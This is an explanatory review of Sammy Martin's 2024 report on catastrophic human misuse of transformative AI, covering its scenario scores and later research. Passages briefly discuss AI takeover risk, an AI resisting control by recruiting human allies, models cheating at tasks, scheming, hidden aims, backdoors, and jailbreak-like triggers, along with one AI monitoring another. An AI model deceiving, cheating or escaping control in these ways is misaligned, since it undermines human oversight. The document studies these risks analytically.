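# Sammy Martin's Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks (2024)

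## What the report covers and how it sorts the risks

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* is an 87-page report by Samuel (Sammy) Martin on how people could cause an existential catastrophe with AI that does what its operators want. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Most discussion of how AI might cause such a catastrophe has concerned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. Martin instead considers what could go wrong without misalignment, including wars fought with new weapons and dictatorships that nobody can overthrow, and judges war to be the biggest threat.

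### Publication and response

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, published the report in autumn 2024 (CLR's citation gives the date as 14 October). Martin's profile on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, lists an AI governance research position with Polaris Ventures and earlier work at CLR. In 2021 Martin published a guide to the ways AI systems might take control from people, and the misuse report is a similar guide to catastrophes that people themselves cause.

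Most of the report consists of thirteen short stories of disaster. After each one, Martin discusses how it could come about and rates from 1 to 10 its plausibility relative to the other stories and its chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Martin then reviews eight weapons technologies. On 11 December 2024 Martin posted a summary, *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), to the Effective Altruism Forum, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has the same text on its site. The summary is a page or two long. It describes three categories of risk and omits the stories, the scores and a fourth category that Martin names but sets aside in the full report.

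Much of the report's evidence predates its publication in 2024. Martin links to press coverage of a leaked Google memo from May 2023 and to a 2023 paper on prompts that make chatbots misbehave. Martin also imagines a future hacking program descended from AutoGPT, an early attempt at an autonomous AI agent from the same year. The statement that general-purpose AI tools "do not exhibit substantial agency or power-seeking tendencies as yet" describes the systems of that period.

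The report drew almost no public reaction. A copy of the forum post shows a score of 12 and no comments. Martin's list of LessWrong posts does not include the misuse summary and has no entries between 4 December 2024 and 17 July 2025. By comparison, the 4 December post, on strategies for governing AI, has 50 points and 10 comments there. Others have proposed competing classifications, but they were working on the same questions independently and were not replying to Martin.

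### The expert survey

The report grew out of a survey of specialists. Martin dates it to 2019, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, put it in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Each respondent had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and then give probabilities for five explanations and a residual "other":

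- "Superintelligence": a single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- "What failure looks like", part 2 (the title is that of a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano): many AIs accidentally acquire a drive for influence in training, and people die out or lose all control once the systems are capable enough.
- "What failure looks like", part 1: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
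- War: a war between humans, which would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- Misuse: deliberate misuse of AI by one or more actors, outside such a war.

The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. Martin adds the medians for war, misuse and other to get around 40%, and treats this as the neglected share of the risk that the report should explore. Medians do not strictly add up, so another result from the survey is a better guide. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50% in total, which leaves about half for everything else.

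The respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents put at least three scenarios at 10% or below. Median confidence was 2 on a seven-point scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answers chosen at random (Martin gives this as "2 out of 7"). Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios could overlap, and that their instructions left it unclear whether to count a catastrophe that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. One respondent remembered being unsure about this. The results are good enough to show that specialists in 2020 did not regard AI takeover as the whole problem, but not to show whether war or misuse is the larger danger.

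Martin made more use of the comments respondents wrote under "other", all of which CLR could access. Respondents described automated infrastructure that becomes fragile, values and institutions that erode over decades, and bureaucracies in which AI makes decisions without human oversight. Martin kept the survey's War category, broadened its Misuse category to include these slower failures and renamed it Decay, and added Totalitarianism for worlds where the problem is too much stability.

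### Misuse, and the difference between a risk and a risk factor

Martin defines misuse as any catastrophe whose main cause is a human decision about AI, including reckless decisions as well as malicious ones. The definition excludes catastrophes in which AI works clearly and directly against its operators' decisions.

Misuse could involve two kinds of AI. The first is generally intelligent planners with what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, roughly an understanding of how their actions would affect their power over people and the world. The second is tools with dangerous capabilities, which match or beat people at particular tasks well enough to transform society but could not replace human control by themselves. A tool does damage only when somebody decides to use it, but a planner might act on its own, so a misuse scenario about planners must also assume that they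 obey.

Martin also separates existential risks from existential risk factors. An asteroid strike is a clear example of a risk because it could cause extinction directly. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Martin's example is a world war that kills a billion people and leaves almost every country with dangerous biological weapons. Humanity survives the war but is far less likely to survive the next crisis. Some events are both. A global dictatorship could end humanity's prospects directly, and its rivals might also rush to build unsafe AI to resist it.

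This leads to a choice between two kinds of remedy. Hazard reduction, such as an arms treaty, makes a specific disaster less likely, while resilience helps society withstand disasters of any kind. Martin thinks misuse calls for both, because a powerful actor must first choose to develop a dangerous capability, which a treaty might prevent, and the damage afterwards depends on how well many institutions cope.

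### The sorting tree

Martin uses a decision tree to sort existential catastrophes not caused by a hostile AI takeover according to how they end. The tree first separates catastrophes in which humans go extinct from those in which they survive. If weapons directly kill everyone in a war driven by AI, the catastrophe is classed as War. Any other extinction, with or without weapons, is classed as Decay, the category in which widespread use of AI had made civilisation fragile.

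The report sorts disasters that humans survive by the permanent social order that limits their future. A visibly horrible order is classed as Totalitarianism. An order that seems acceptable to the people living under it but falls far short of what was possible is a "non-anthropocentric" disaster. Martin's examples include continued animal suffering, conscious AIs that suffer, and a world permanently stuck with values that are merely passable. Martin puts question marks in place of a verdict on this category and declares it outside the scope of the report. The summary post omits it.

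| Category | How the catastrophe ends | Scored stories |
|---|---|---|
| War | Extinction through weapons, in a war that AI drove | 2 |
| Decay | Extinction through weapons outside war, or through a fragile civilisation | 6 |
| Totalitarianism | A permanent order that is visibly horrible | 5 |
| Non-anthropocentric disaster | A permanent order that looks acceptable but loses great value | None |

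Variations on the story "21st Century Visigoths" show how the tree can sort one technology into three categories. In the story, AI makes destructive weapons cheap and available to small groups, and a terrorist cell releases an engineered disease that kills more than half of humanity. The survivors live in a world where anyone might do the same again. If a later attack killed them all, the story would belong under Decay, because weapons would have caused human extinction without a war. If an army had released the same disease during a war between great powers, it would belong under War. If governments had prevented the attack by watching everyone and had never stopped, it would belong under Totalitarianism. Martin accepts that the Visigoths story has much in common with the war scenarios.

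Some of Martin's stories do not fit the tree. "Heaven on Earth", in which people retreat into addictive virtual worlds, is under Decay, although humanity need not go extinct in it. "Hell on Earth", in which ideologies that glorify suffering take over human values, is also under Decay, but its ending looks more like a horrible permanent order. Elsewhere Martin defines Decay more loosely, to include a destructive drift in values, and that definition fits these stories better. In practice, the category holds a mix of catastrophes that have no decisive event.

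Martin does not sort the tree by time or by actor. The report divides only the weapons technologies into near-term, intermediate and long-term, and it lists the actors to worry about, such as authoritarian governments and terrorist groups, only in the recommendations.

### The boundary between misuse and misalignment

Martin concedes that the subject has no sharp boundary. Almost nobody wants an existential catastrophe, so bad human decisions play some part in every scenario, including those in which AI takes over. A misaligned system can also be misused, and misuse may involve handing decisions to AI that then behaves unexpectedly. In the appendix, Martin excludes conflicts that AIs start because they are bad at cooperating, but then writes that wars due entirely to failed bargaining between AIs "are covered by this report". Those words link to a separate CLR series on conflict between AIs,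 which is probably the report Martin meant.

Martin keeps the term "misuse" for practical reasons. Technical fixes do less against misuse than against misalignment, and many misuse risks will not at first look like a problem that all of humanity shares. A misaligned AI can harm two rival states alike, but each may see its own AI weapon as protection. Martin rejects "structural risk" as a substitute because researchers use it for the pressures that make developers cut corners and build dangerous AI, which are not the report's subject.

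In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk drawing on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to pursue a goal on its own, and events will then look much as they would if the AI had chosen the goal itself. The technical defences also overlap. Monitoring users and monitoring AIs require many of the same tools. Detecting a model that hides its aims resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change a model's behaviour. One AI sending another a message that sets off bad behaviour resembles a person jailbreaking a chatbot by finding words that get past its safeguards.

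Ngo's argument about governance is a more serious problem for a classification like Martin's, because "misuse" groups together actors who must be countered with opposite policies. Restricting openly available models makes sense as a defence against terrorists with biological weapons. But a state with a weapons programme will have powerful AI regardless, and open models may help everyone else defend themselves. Ngo would speak instead of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, and would mostly ignore who is in charge of it.

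The point about actors is sound, and it applies to Martin's tree because the tree sorts risks by how they end. Ignoring who is in charge is harder to defend. Martin relies on arms control and deterrence for the war scenarios, and these work by changing what human leaders expect to gain or lose. They may have no effect on an AI that has other goals and is using those leaders. So it matters whether the leaders or the AI are making the decisions, though outsiders may be unable to find out. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported a lecture in which Christiano said that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies, and that ordinary people would not know whether they were seeing a problem with AI or a government or company abusing it.

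Researchers at Google DeepMind kept the distinction but made misuse much narrower. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the dangers into four areas according to the defences they need:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
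- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it.

Much of Decay would fall outside misuse on this scheme. In "Misaligned Metrics", Martin's story of unreliable AI in medicine, finance and welfare offices, the individual errors would count as mistakes and society's failure to correct them as a structural risk. Other stories have no obvious place because the developer is the wrongdoer, so the harm doesn't go against the developer's intent. In one, a dominant AI company corrupts its regulators, and in another, a company uses its own obedient superintelligence to seize the world. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and are not exhaustive. They leave out mistakes, and they also leave out structural risks because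 these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. In this technical plan for a leading developer, they therefore leave to others much of what Martin wanted to draw attention to.

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, offered a classification closer to Martin's. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, lists five overlapping families of bad outcome: catastrophic misuse (chiefly cyberattacks and biological or similar weapons), loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people gaining power over a democracy, a shift of world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser failures add up to disaster. Martin's Totalitarianism category covers two of these, and the hot mess resembles his Decay category.

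Barak's list has no separate family for war. War appears at the end of Barak's sketch of a "hot mess", where job losses, a terrorist attack and a government clampdown lead to a secret race between the United States and China, until one side has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Barak guesses that if the transition to advanced AI ends badly, the hot mess is the most likely way. Martin ranks war above Decay, arguing that diffuse decline has no clear path to extinction. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Barak is considering anything that would go very badly for the United States or humanity, a lower bar than existential catastrophe, and the worst point of the sketch is the kind of war that Martin fears.

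### The baseline and its two assumptions

Martin bases every score on one imagined future, ten to twenty years ahead. In it, AI has spread to almost every kind of work, factories in rich countries run with hardly any staff, and regulation is haphazard. The leading military powers own large arsenals of autonomous weapons. People still run the world, but most expect superintelligence within a decade. Martin admits that the scores don't account for the possibility that "we're just basically wrong about this".

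Misuse can be the main worry in such a world only if change takes years, so that human organisations with dangerous AI are the main actors for a long period. The AI must also be aligned or passive enough that misalignment doesn't overshadow misuse.

Recent measurements cast doubt on the assumption of slow change. The nonprofit METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), task length doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some capabilities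 still growing exponentially. AI lags behind on work that depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one leading company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

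A very short interval between dangerous AI and superintelligence would undo Martin's baseline. An earlier date for powerful AI alone would not, since Martin allows that some scenarios may arrive sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating itself all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. The long period in which people have dangerous AI and remain in charge therefore looks less likely than it did in 2024, but the evidence has not ruled it out.

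Christiano's lectures in Toronto in November 2026 challenge the assumption about alignment. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened by saying the risk of an AI takeover in the next three years was high. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the estimate for the coming year alone. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

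Barak interprets the behaviour of current models more hopefully. Barak considers their failures "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or carry it out over-eagerly, but does not pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, one AI can still be trusted to monitor another. Barak does not rule out scheming in more capable systems, and evidence about today's models cannot establish what their successors will do.

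Christiano's ordering of the dangers would not surprise Martin, who writes in the report's appendix that misaligned AI plausibly accounts for most existential risk. A war story's high score therefore ranks it only against the other stories in the baseline, and doesn't make it more likely in reality than takeover. Human wrongdoing also remains a danger in a fast transition. In the same interview, Christiano argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could then not risk slowing down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

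## Scenarios of social breakdown and lasting tyranny, and how they are scored

Martin scores the thirteen stories by "initial intuition and judgement" and uses the scores to identify which deserve more research.

### The two scores

The plausibility scores only rank the stories, so a story with a 6 is more likely than one with a 3, but not necessarily twice as likely. On the same scale, Martin would give about 4 to an AI takeover like the one in part 2 of "What failure looks like", and five of the thirteen stories score higher.

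On the severity scale, 10 means a story would certainly end in existential catastrophe. The scores don't always fit this definition. Cascading Collapse, in which a computer virus brings down an automated economy, gets a 4, yet Martin writes that it seems very unlikely to cause human extinction and compares the damage to a major non-nuclear war. 21st Century Visigoths gets an 8, but Martin later lists it among scenarios that "seem unlikely to lead to existential catastrophe by themselves". Severity is safer to treat as a second ranking, which mixes the damage a disaster would do with the chance that humanity never recovers.

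| Category | Scenario | What goes wrong | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Misaligned Metrics | Unreliable AI spreads everywhere | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | Unchallengeable Monopoly | One reckless company escapes all control | 6 | 3 |
| Decay | Cascading Collapse | A virus cripples an automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | Heaven on Earth | People retreat into addictive virtual worlds | 3 | 4 |
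| Decay | Hell on Earth | Ideologies that glorify suffering take hold | 2 | 8 |
| Decay | 21st Century Visigoths | Small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |
| Totalitarianism | 2084 | A dictatorship conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Totalitarianism | Silent Strings | A totalitarian ideology spreads by persuasion | 3 | 5 |
| Totalitarianism | Freedom in Security | Emergency surveillance becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
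| Totalitarianism | Let Them Eat Cake | Most people lose all economic leverage | 6 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company seizes power with obedient AI | 3 | 4 |
| War | The 60 Second War | An arms race ends in all-out war | 4 | 9 |
| War | Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm leads to nuclear war | 5 | 7 |

### Comparing the scenarios

Martin's plausibility and severity scores are both rankings, so multiplying them would be meaningless. But a story that scores at least as high as another on both scales, and higher on one, is the greater worry by Martin's own judgement. Visigoths, a Decay story, therefore outranks Catalytic Conflict, one of the two war stories. Both get 5 for plausibility, but Visigoths gets 8 for severity and Catalytic Conflict gets 7.

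Only four stories are unbeaten in this way: Misaligned Metrics, Let Them Eat Cake, Visigoths and the 60 Second War. The scores do not determine which of the four matters most, and small changes to them would alter the list. If Catalytic Conflict scored one point higher on plausibility, it would join the list and Let Them Eat Cake would drop out. Martin meant to prioritize stories with high scores on both scales, but no story scores above 5 on both.

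Martin also gives a verdict on each category, and the verdicts don't always match the scores:

- War: high severity and moderate plausibility. Martin considers it the biggest threat overall, while allowing that Visigoths may be comparable.
- Decay: high plausibility and moderate to low severity. This suits Misaligned Metrics and Unchallengeable Monopoly, but three of the six Decay stories are no more plausible than the 60 Second War.
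- Totalitarianism: low plausibility and moderate to high severity. Yet Let Them Eat Cake has a 6 for plausibility, which only Misaligned Metrics exceeds.

The verdict on Totalitarianism makes sense if it refers only to a worldwide dictatorship. For that to happen, AI would have to give tyrannies an extreme advantage over free societies, and Martin has seen no good evidence that it would. The rich in Let Them Eat Cake have no ideology to impose and may not need much repression. The severity verdict also depends on the dictatorship being stable, whereas the individual scores, all between 4 and 6, reflect the chance that it would fall.

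Martin's case for putting war first therefore depends on arguments other than the scores. Devastating wars have happened before, and Martin can name specific AI technologies that could make another more likely. The other categories involve social changes with much less precedent.

### Unreliable AI, monopoly and fragile infrastructure

In Misaligned Metrics, no AI company can keep its lead, and dozens of competitors rush out imitations. Once a system is slightly better than the average worker at a task, copying it is so cheap that businesses and governments adopt it despite its mistakes. The harm is hard to trace and American politicians turn AI safety into a partisan quarrel, so nobody fixes the problem. Martin doubts that the problem would go unfixed, because a really bad outcome would happen only if there were almost no coherent response, and people are slow to trust untested technology.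 Martin also warns that a scenario isn't more likely than not just because it continues present trends.

In Unchallengeable Monopoly, by contrast, a company called AdvanTech guards its models, buys up promising rivals and uses AI persuasion to win over politicians and the public while it covers up the damage its products do. Tobacco companies are a precedent for such corruption, but most firms do not depend on selling harmful products. Martin suggests that unprecedented profits might change that, and that executives might fall for their own persuasion tools. Martin is unsure whether any company could keep its technical secrets long enough, and does not object to a monopoly that listens to safety advice and cooperates with governments.

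In Cascading Collapse, hackers working for a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system with a virus. Because much of the world relies on the same software and chips, the failure spreads within hours to hospitals, transport and defence, and tens of millions of people lose their savings and income. For this to happen, society must be competent enough to automate nearly everything but careless enough to leave a common weakness in all of it. Martin thinks this combination is unlikely unless the weakness is inherent in the technology. It might be, since researchers have found prompts that make language models misbehave and often work on different models. But well-designed automation could also be sturdier than the systems it replaces.

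### Corrupted values

In the Heaven on Earth scenario, companies design AI companions and personalised entertainment to hold people's attention, and users' values change until they approve of a life their earlier selves would have rejected. Martin doubts that products built merely to be engaging could change values so deeply, and expects fierce cultural opposition in many countries. The new way of life also might not last, because no one would be enforcing it.

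In Hell on Earth, extremists use AI to find vulnerable people and draw them into movements that treat suffering as noble or purifying. Martin gives the story the joint lowest plausibility score because it requires either a dedicated group with very powerful persuasion tools or some natural advantage for cruel ideologies. There is no obvious candidate for such a group. The severity score is high because a future of permanent mass suffering could be worse than extinction. Martin's precedents are the romantic militarism before the First World War, fascism and Salafi jihadism, which won tens to hundreds of millions of followers largely without forced conversion.

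Some of the values in this story may already be common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of 1,084 people on whether humanity should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed, confirmed in a separate question that the punishment should last forever, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did all three. The samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and answering a question about an imaginary hell is very different from supporting a political programme. Still, fanatics who controlled an obedient AI could act on such wishes without first converting everyone else, which is the step Martin finds hardest to believe.

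### Five routes to tyranny

In the story called 2084, the most direct of the scenarios, accidents and political crises hold back AI in the West, and China takes the lead, seizes Taiwan, becomes totalitarian and conquers the world. Martin considers the successful conquest the least plausible step. China would need to be confident of winning a nuclear war, which Martin compares to a military lead of a hundred years or more, and technology usually spreads too fast for such a lead.

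The Silent Strings scenario ends similarly, but mostly without armies. Radical groups allied with the Chinese Communist Party make other countries dependent on their trade, sell them surveillance systems and use AI propaganda to present dictatorship as the only protection against dangerous AI. The alliance does not exist today, would have to hold together for years and would need to win over populations with very different values. Martin thinks it is unlikely to take over the whole world without a war.

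In the Freedom in Security scenario, tyranny develops within an alliance of democracies founded in 2035 to guard against rogue AI and AI misuse. After a series of terrorist attacks, the alliance introduces mass surveillance that is meant to be temporary but never ends. Persuasion tools built to counter foreign propaganda also distort the alliance's own decisions. Martin finds milder versions of this scenario much more plausible, because courts, interest groups and public opinion would resist a full slide into totalitarianism.

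In the Let Them Eat Cake scenario, AI does almost all work, the owners of automated companies receive almost all the income, and most people live on a basic allowance. This could happen without an emergency or conspiracy. Most people cannot strike or revolt, because nobody needs their labour and the police and army are automated too. The scenario is weakest in assuming that governments fail to act, since even modest redistribution would prevent poverty in such a rich economy. Martin still finds this failure believable, given political polarisation and the influence that a few dominant AI companies would have.

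A "pivotal act" is a drastic step by the first group with very powerful AI to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. In the Authoritarian Pivotal Act scenario, a company called AlphaBrain secretly builds an obedient superintelligence, makes governments dependent on it, disables the armed forces that resist and becomes a world government. Martin doubts that a rogue company could solve alignment alone, keep the project secret and still attract the staff it needed.

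### How persuasive AI has become

Martin calls persuasion technology a "wild card". A totalitarian takeover seems to require either overwhelming force or extremely effective persuasion, and Martin suspected that only strong superintelligence could be that persuasive. Several large experiments have since measured how persuasive AI is.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI for two to ten turns and rated their agreement with statements about it before and after. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a written message did, so they must have moved people by about 10 points in total. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

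According to University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the experiments covered about 91,000 conversations, and researchers could train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. Scientific American reported that knowing more about the person made little difference to persuasiveness. The biggest gains in persuasiveness came from training and from instructions to present evidence. But the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

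AI can also affect how people feel about candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants before the 2024 US presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

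*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with five classes of human persuader, including political canvassers, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. The AI models changed political attitudes more than the human experts did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on people's actions as well as their views.

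These results undermine Martin's description of persuasion technology as speculative and make AdvanTech's manipulation of the public easier to believe. They give less support to Hell on Earth and Silent Strings. Personal information added little in the British experiments, whereas Martin imagines propaganda that exploits each person's psychological weaknesses. Moving someone 10 points on a single issue, with more than half the effect gone in a month, is also very different from converting a population to totalitarianism. And if small models can persuade as well as large ones, a movement's opponents can use them too, unless the movement controls which AIs people can talk to.

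### Seizures of power by small groups

Martin gives Authoritarian Pivotal Act only a 3 for plausibility, but the score is for an extreme version in which a private company secretly takes over the world. Taking over a single country would be easier. Past coups have needed soldiers and officials who were willing to obey. AI that could do their work would remove this need, and a president or general would already have the authority to deploy it. Such a leader could also buy AI that others had aligned, so Martin's doubts about secrecy and technical skill apply less to this case.

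None of the thirteen stories is about a coup of this kind, although Barak's list of bad outcomes has a separate category for a few people gaining power over a democracy. Martin comes closest when discussing what would happen if a government rather than a company controlled the superintelligence. An authoritarian government with unchallengeable power and a good excuse to use it would probably not become less authoritarian.

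A coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe if other countries remain free and strong. It would become one only if the new regime lasted and spread, so its severity score should probably be lower than a world dictatorship's. History still gives reason to worry about who might take power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. The post recommends preventing AI-enabled coups because fanatical and malevolent people are especially prone to grabbing power.

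Martin writes that totalitarian scenarios become more worrying if AI progress is very fast and alignment succeeds, because whoever controls the first aligned superintelligence could take over easily. In 2024 Martin thought this combination was not very likely. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes very fast progress more likely, but it is not evidence about whether alignment will succeed.

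### Preventing misuse without concentrating power

Many defences against terrorism with AI involve watching people more closely or letting fewer people have powerful AI, and both make tyranny easier. Martin rates terrorism as the greater danger, with Visigoths scoring higher than Freedom in Security on plausibility and severity. But the two risks are connected, because terrorist attacks persuade the democracies in Freedom in Security to accept surveillance. Martin admits that some extra surveillance might be necessary, and that outsiders could find it extremely difficult to tell when it had gone too far.

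Martin returned to this conflict in December 2024. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three plans:

- Cooperative Development: regulation gives responsible developers a lead, which they use to build defences, and many aligned AI systems share the work of protection.
- Strategic Advantage: the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI before anyone else.
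- Global Moratorium: governments jointly halt or slow the most advanced AI, mainly by controlling the computing power needed to train it.

Martin and colleagues regard Cooperative Development as the default and Strategic Advantage as the plan that itself carries the most risk, because it gives great power to one actor who could be corrupted. They favour Strategic Advantage when alignment is easy, advanced AI is less than five years away and dangerous technologies are outpacing defences. The misuse report warns of totalitarianism when alignment is easy and progress is rapid, so the plan looks most attractive under the conditions that would make its power easiest to abuse.

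One reader raised a similar objection in the comments. An aligned AI in this sense does what its creator intends, which need not be ethical, and the reader questioned the assumption that American control would turn out better than Chinese control. Martin replied that American control would be better, but that the main question was whether centralised development "under any actor" was preferable to letting the technology spread to potentially malicious people. Martin also accepted that accounting for uncertainty about alignment and timing would make a moratorium look better than the analysis suggested.

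Other commenters argued about whether a moratorium could avoid tyranny. One thought a moratorium would require a totalitarian world government that controlled personal computers. Another compared computing power to pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that governments restrict because people use it to make methamphetamine. The first replied that some pseudoephedrine still gets past the restrictions, and that a single failure with AI might let someone kill most of humanity. The answer depends partly on how much computing power dangerous AI needs. If it needs a large data centre, governments can concentrate on a few companies, but if a home computer is enough, they would have to watch almost everyone.

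## Scenarios of mass terrorism and war

Martin considers weapons the clearest route from misuse to human extinction. Three of the thirteen stories take this route: 21st Century Visigoths, the 60 Second War and Catalytic Conflict. Each story requires a long series of events, and Martin identifies a step in each that might not happen. Martin also cites Christiano, who attributed about 40% of the probability of any catastrophe other than an AI takeover to "more destructive wars or terrorism".

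### 21st Century Visigoths

The scenario starts with software for cyberattacks that is much easier to train and deploy than software for defence. Small groups can crash a power grid, and governments cannot keep up despite spending far more. AI also helps terrorists with what Martin regards as one of their main difficulties, which is recruiting people with advanced technical skills and keeping them committed to mass killing. The police raid illegal laboratories, but eventually a poorly funded cell in Syria, descended from Islamic State, uses a stolen AI model to develop a disease far more destructive than any natural pandemic. The cell wants to break the power of the United States and its allies, and cares too little about the disease spreading elsewhere.

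Martin also describes a variant in which small groups still cannot train advanced AI or invent new weapons, but copied models and cheap autonomous weapons make every cartel, militia and rebel group more powerful. Governments militarise in response, and more states collapse into civil war.

Martin mainly doubts that defenders would have no effective response. Some dangerous capabilities could spread widely, but Martin found none that could do catastrophic damage worldwide without running into shortages of materials. Few attackers would want to kill everyone, and a single attack by a weak group probably wouldn't kill everyone anyway. Extinction would therefore usually also require the first attack to leave society too disrupted to build defences or stop the weapons from spreading further.

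### The 60 Second War

In one scenario, China and the United States each believe that a lead of a few months in AI could bring absolute dominance. Automated factories mass-produce new weapons almost as soon as AI has designed them, and most of these weapons give the attacker an advantage. Each side becomes less sure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. Both then unveil weapons worse than nuclear ones, meant as the ultimate deterrent.

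In this scenario, China deliberately starts a war by invading Taiwan, perhaps to seize the chipmaker TSMC, and the United States defends the island. Both militaries have delegated so much to AI that nobody can recall the forces or keep up with events. Once conventional attacks have done enough damage to civilian targets, one side starts attacking the enemy's population directly, and the war leaves only scattered bands of survivors.

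Martin finds it hardest to believe that both countries would build and use weapons with no sensible military purpose. China has not sought to exterminate populations, and both countries have strong reasons to avoid weapons that the whole world condemns. However, the Soviet Union spent years on a biological weapons programme of doubtful military value. Martin also thinks the scenario needs a better explanation of why nuclear deterrence would fail completely.

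A war could start without such a failure. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy said that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion, intense competition or even the risk of outright war. According to the interview's summary, fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt. These points make the first half of Martin's story easier to believe, but not the use of doomsday weapons at the end.

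Specialists have not settled which of Martin's two weapons scenarios is the better guide to the risk. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance, as in the 60 Second War, or mainly give more people the means of destruction, as in Visigoths.

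### Catalytic Conflict

In one scenario, AI helps to start the war, but existing nuclear weapons do most of the damage. Russia acquires drone swarms and an automated monitoring system, which alarms NATO. During a Russian exercise near the border, the system malfunctions and misclassifies the exercise as a real drone launch. NATO's leaders have no time to check, so they order a pre-emptive strike. NATO's drones rout the Russian army, and Russia uses tactical nuclear weapons to stop the advance. Each side then fears that the other is about to destroy its nuclear forces, so both launch everything they have.

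Martin's main doubt is whether a false alarm would lead to a full-scale war. It is hard to imagine a nuclear launch without the approval of heads of state, and leaders would probably insist on being able to halt automated actions. But the leaders in the story do decide to strike, with little time and without accurate information. Martin also does not explain why a fault in Russia's own monitoring system would convince NATO that Russia was attacking.

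Martin thinks nuclear war alone probably would not cause extinction through nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could produce. One contributor to the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a nuclear war could wreck international cooperation, or lead to the release of biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them. On that view, Catalytic Conflict is mainly a risk factor.

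### The five steps from a new weapon to a catastrophe

To compare weapons, Martin divides the path to catastrophe into five steps:

1. AI becomes capable of contributing to the weapon (C).
2. Somebody builds and deploys it (B).
3. A war starts (W).
4. The war escalates to total war (E).
5. A catastrophe that ends civilisation follows (X).

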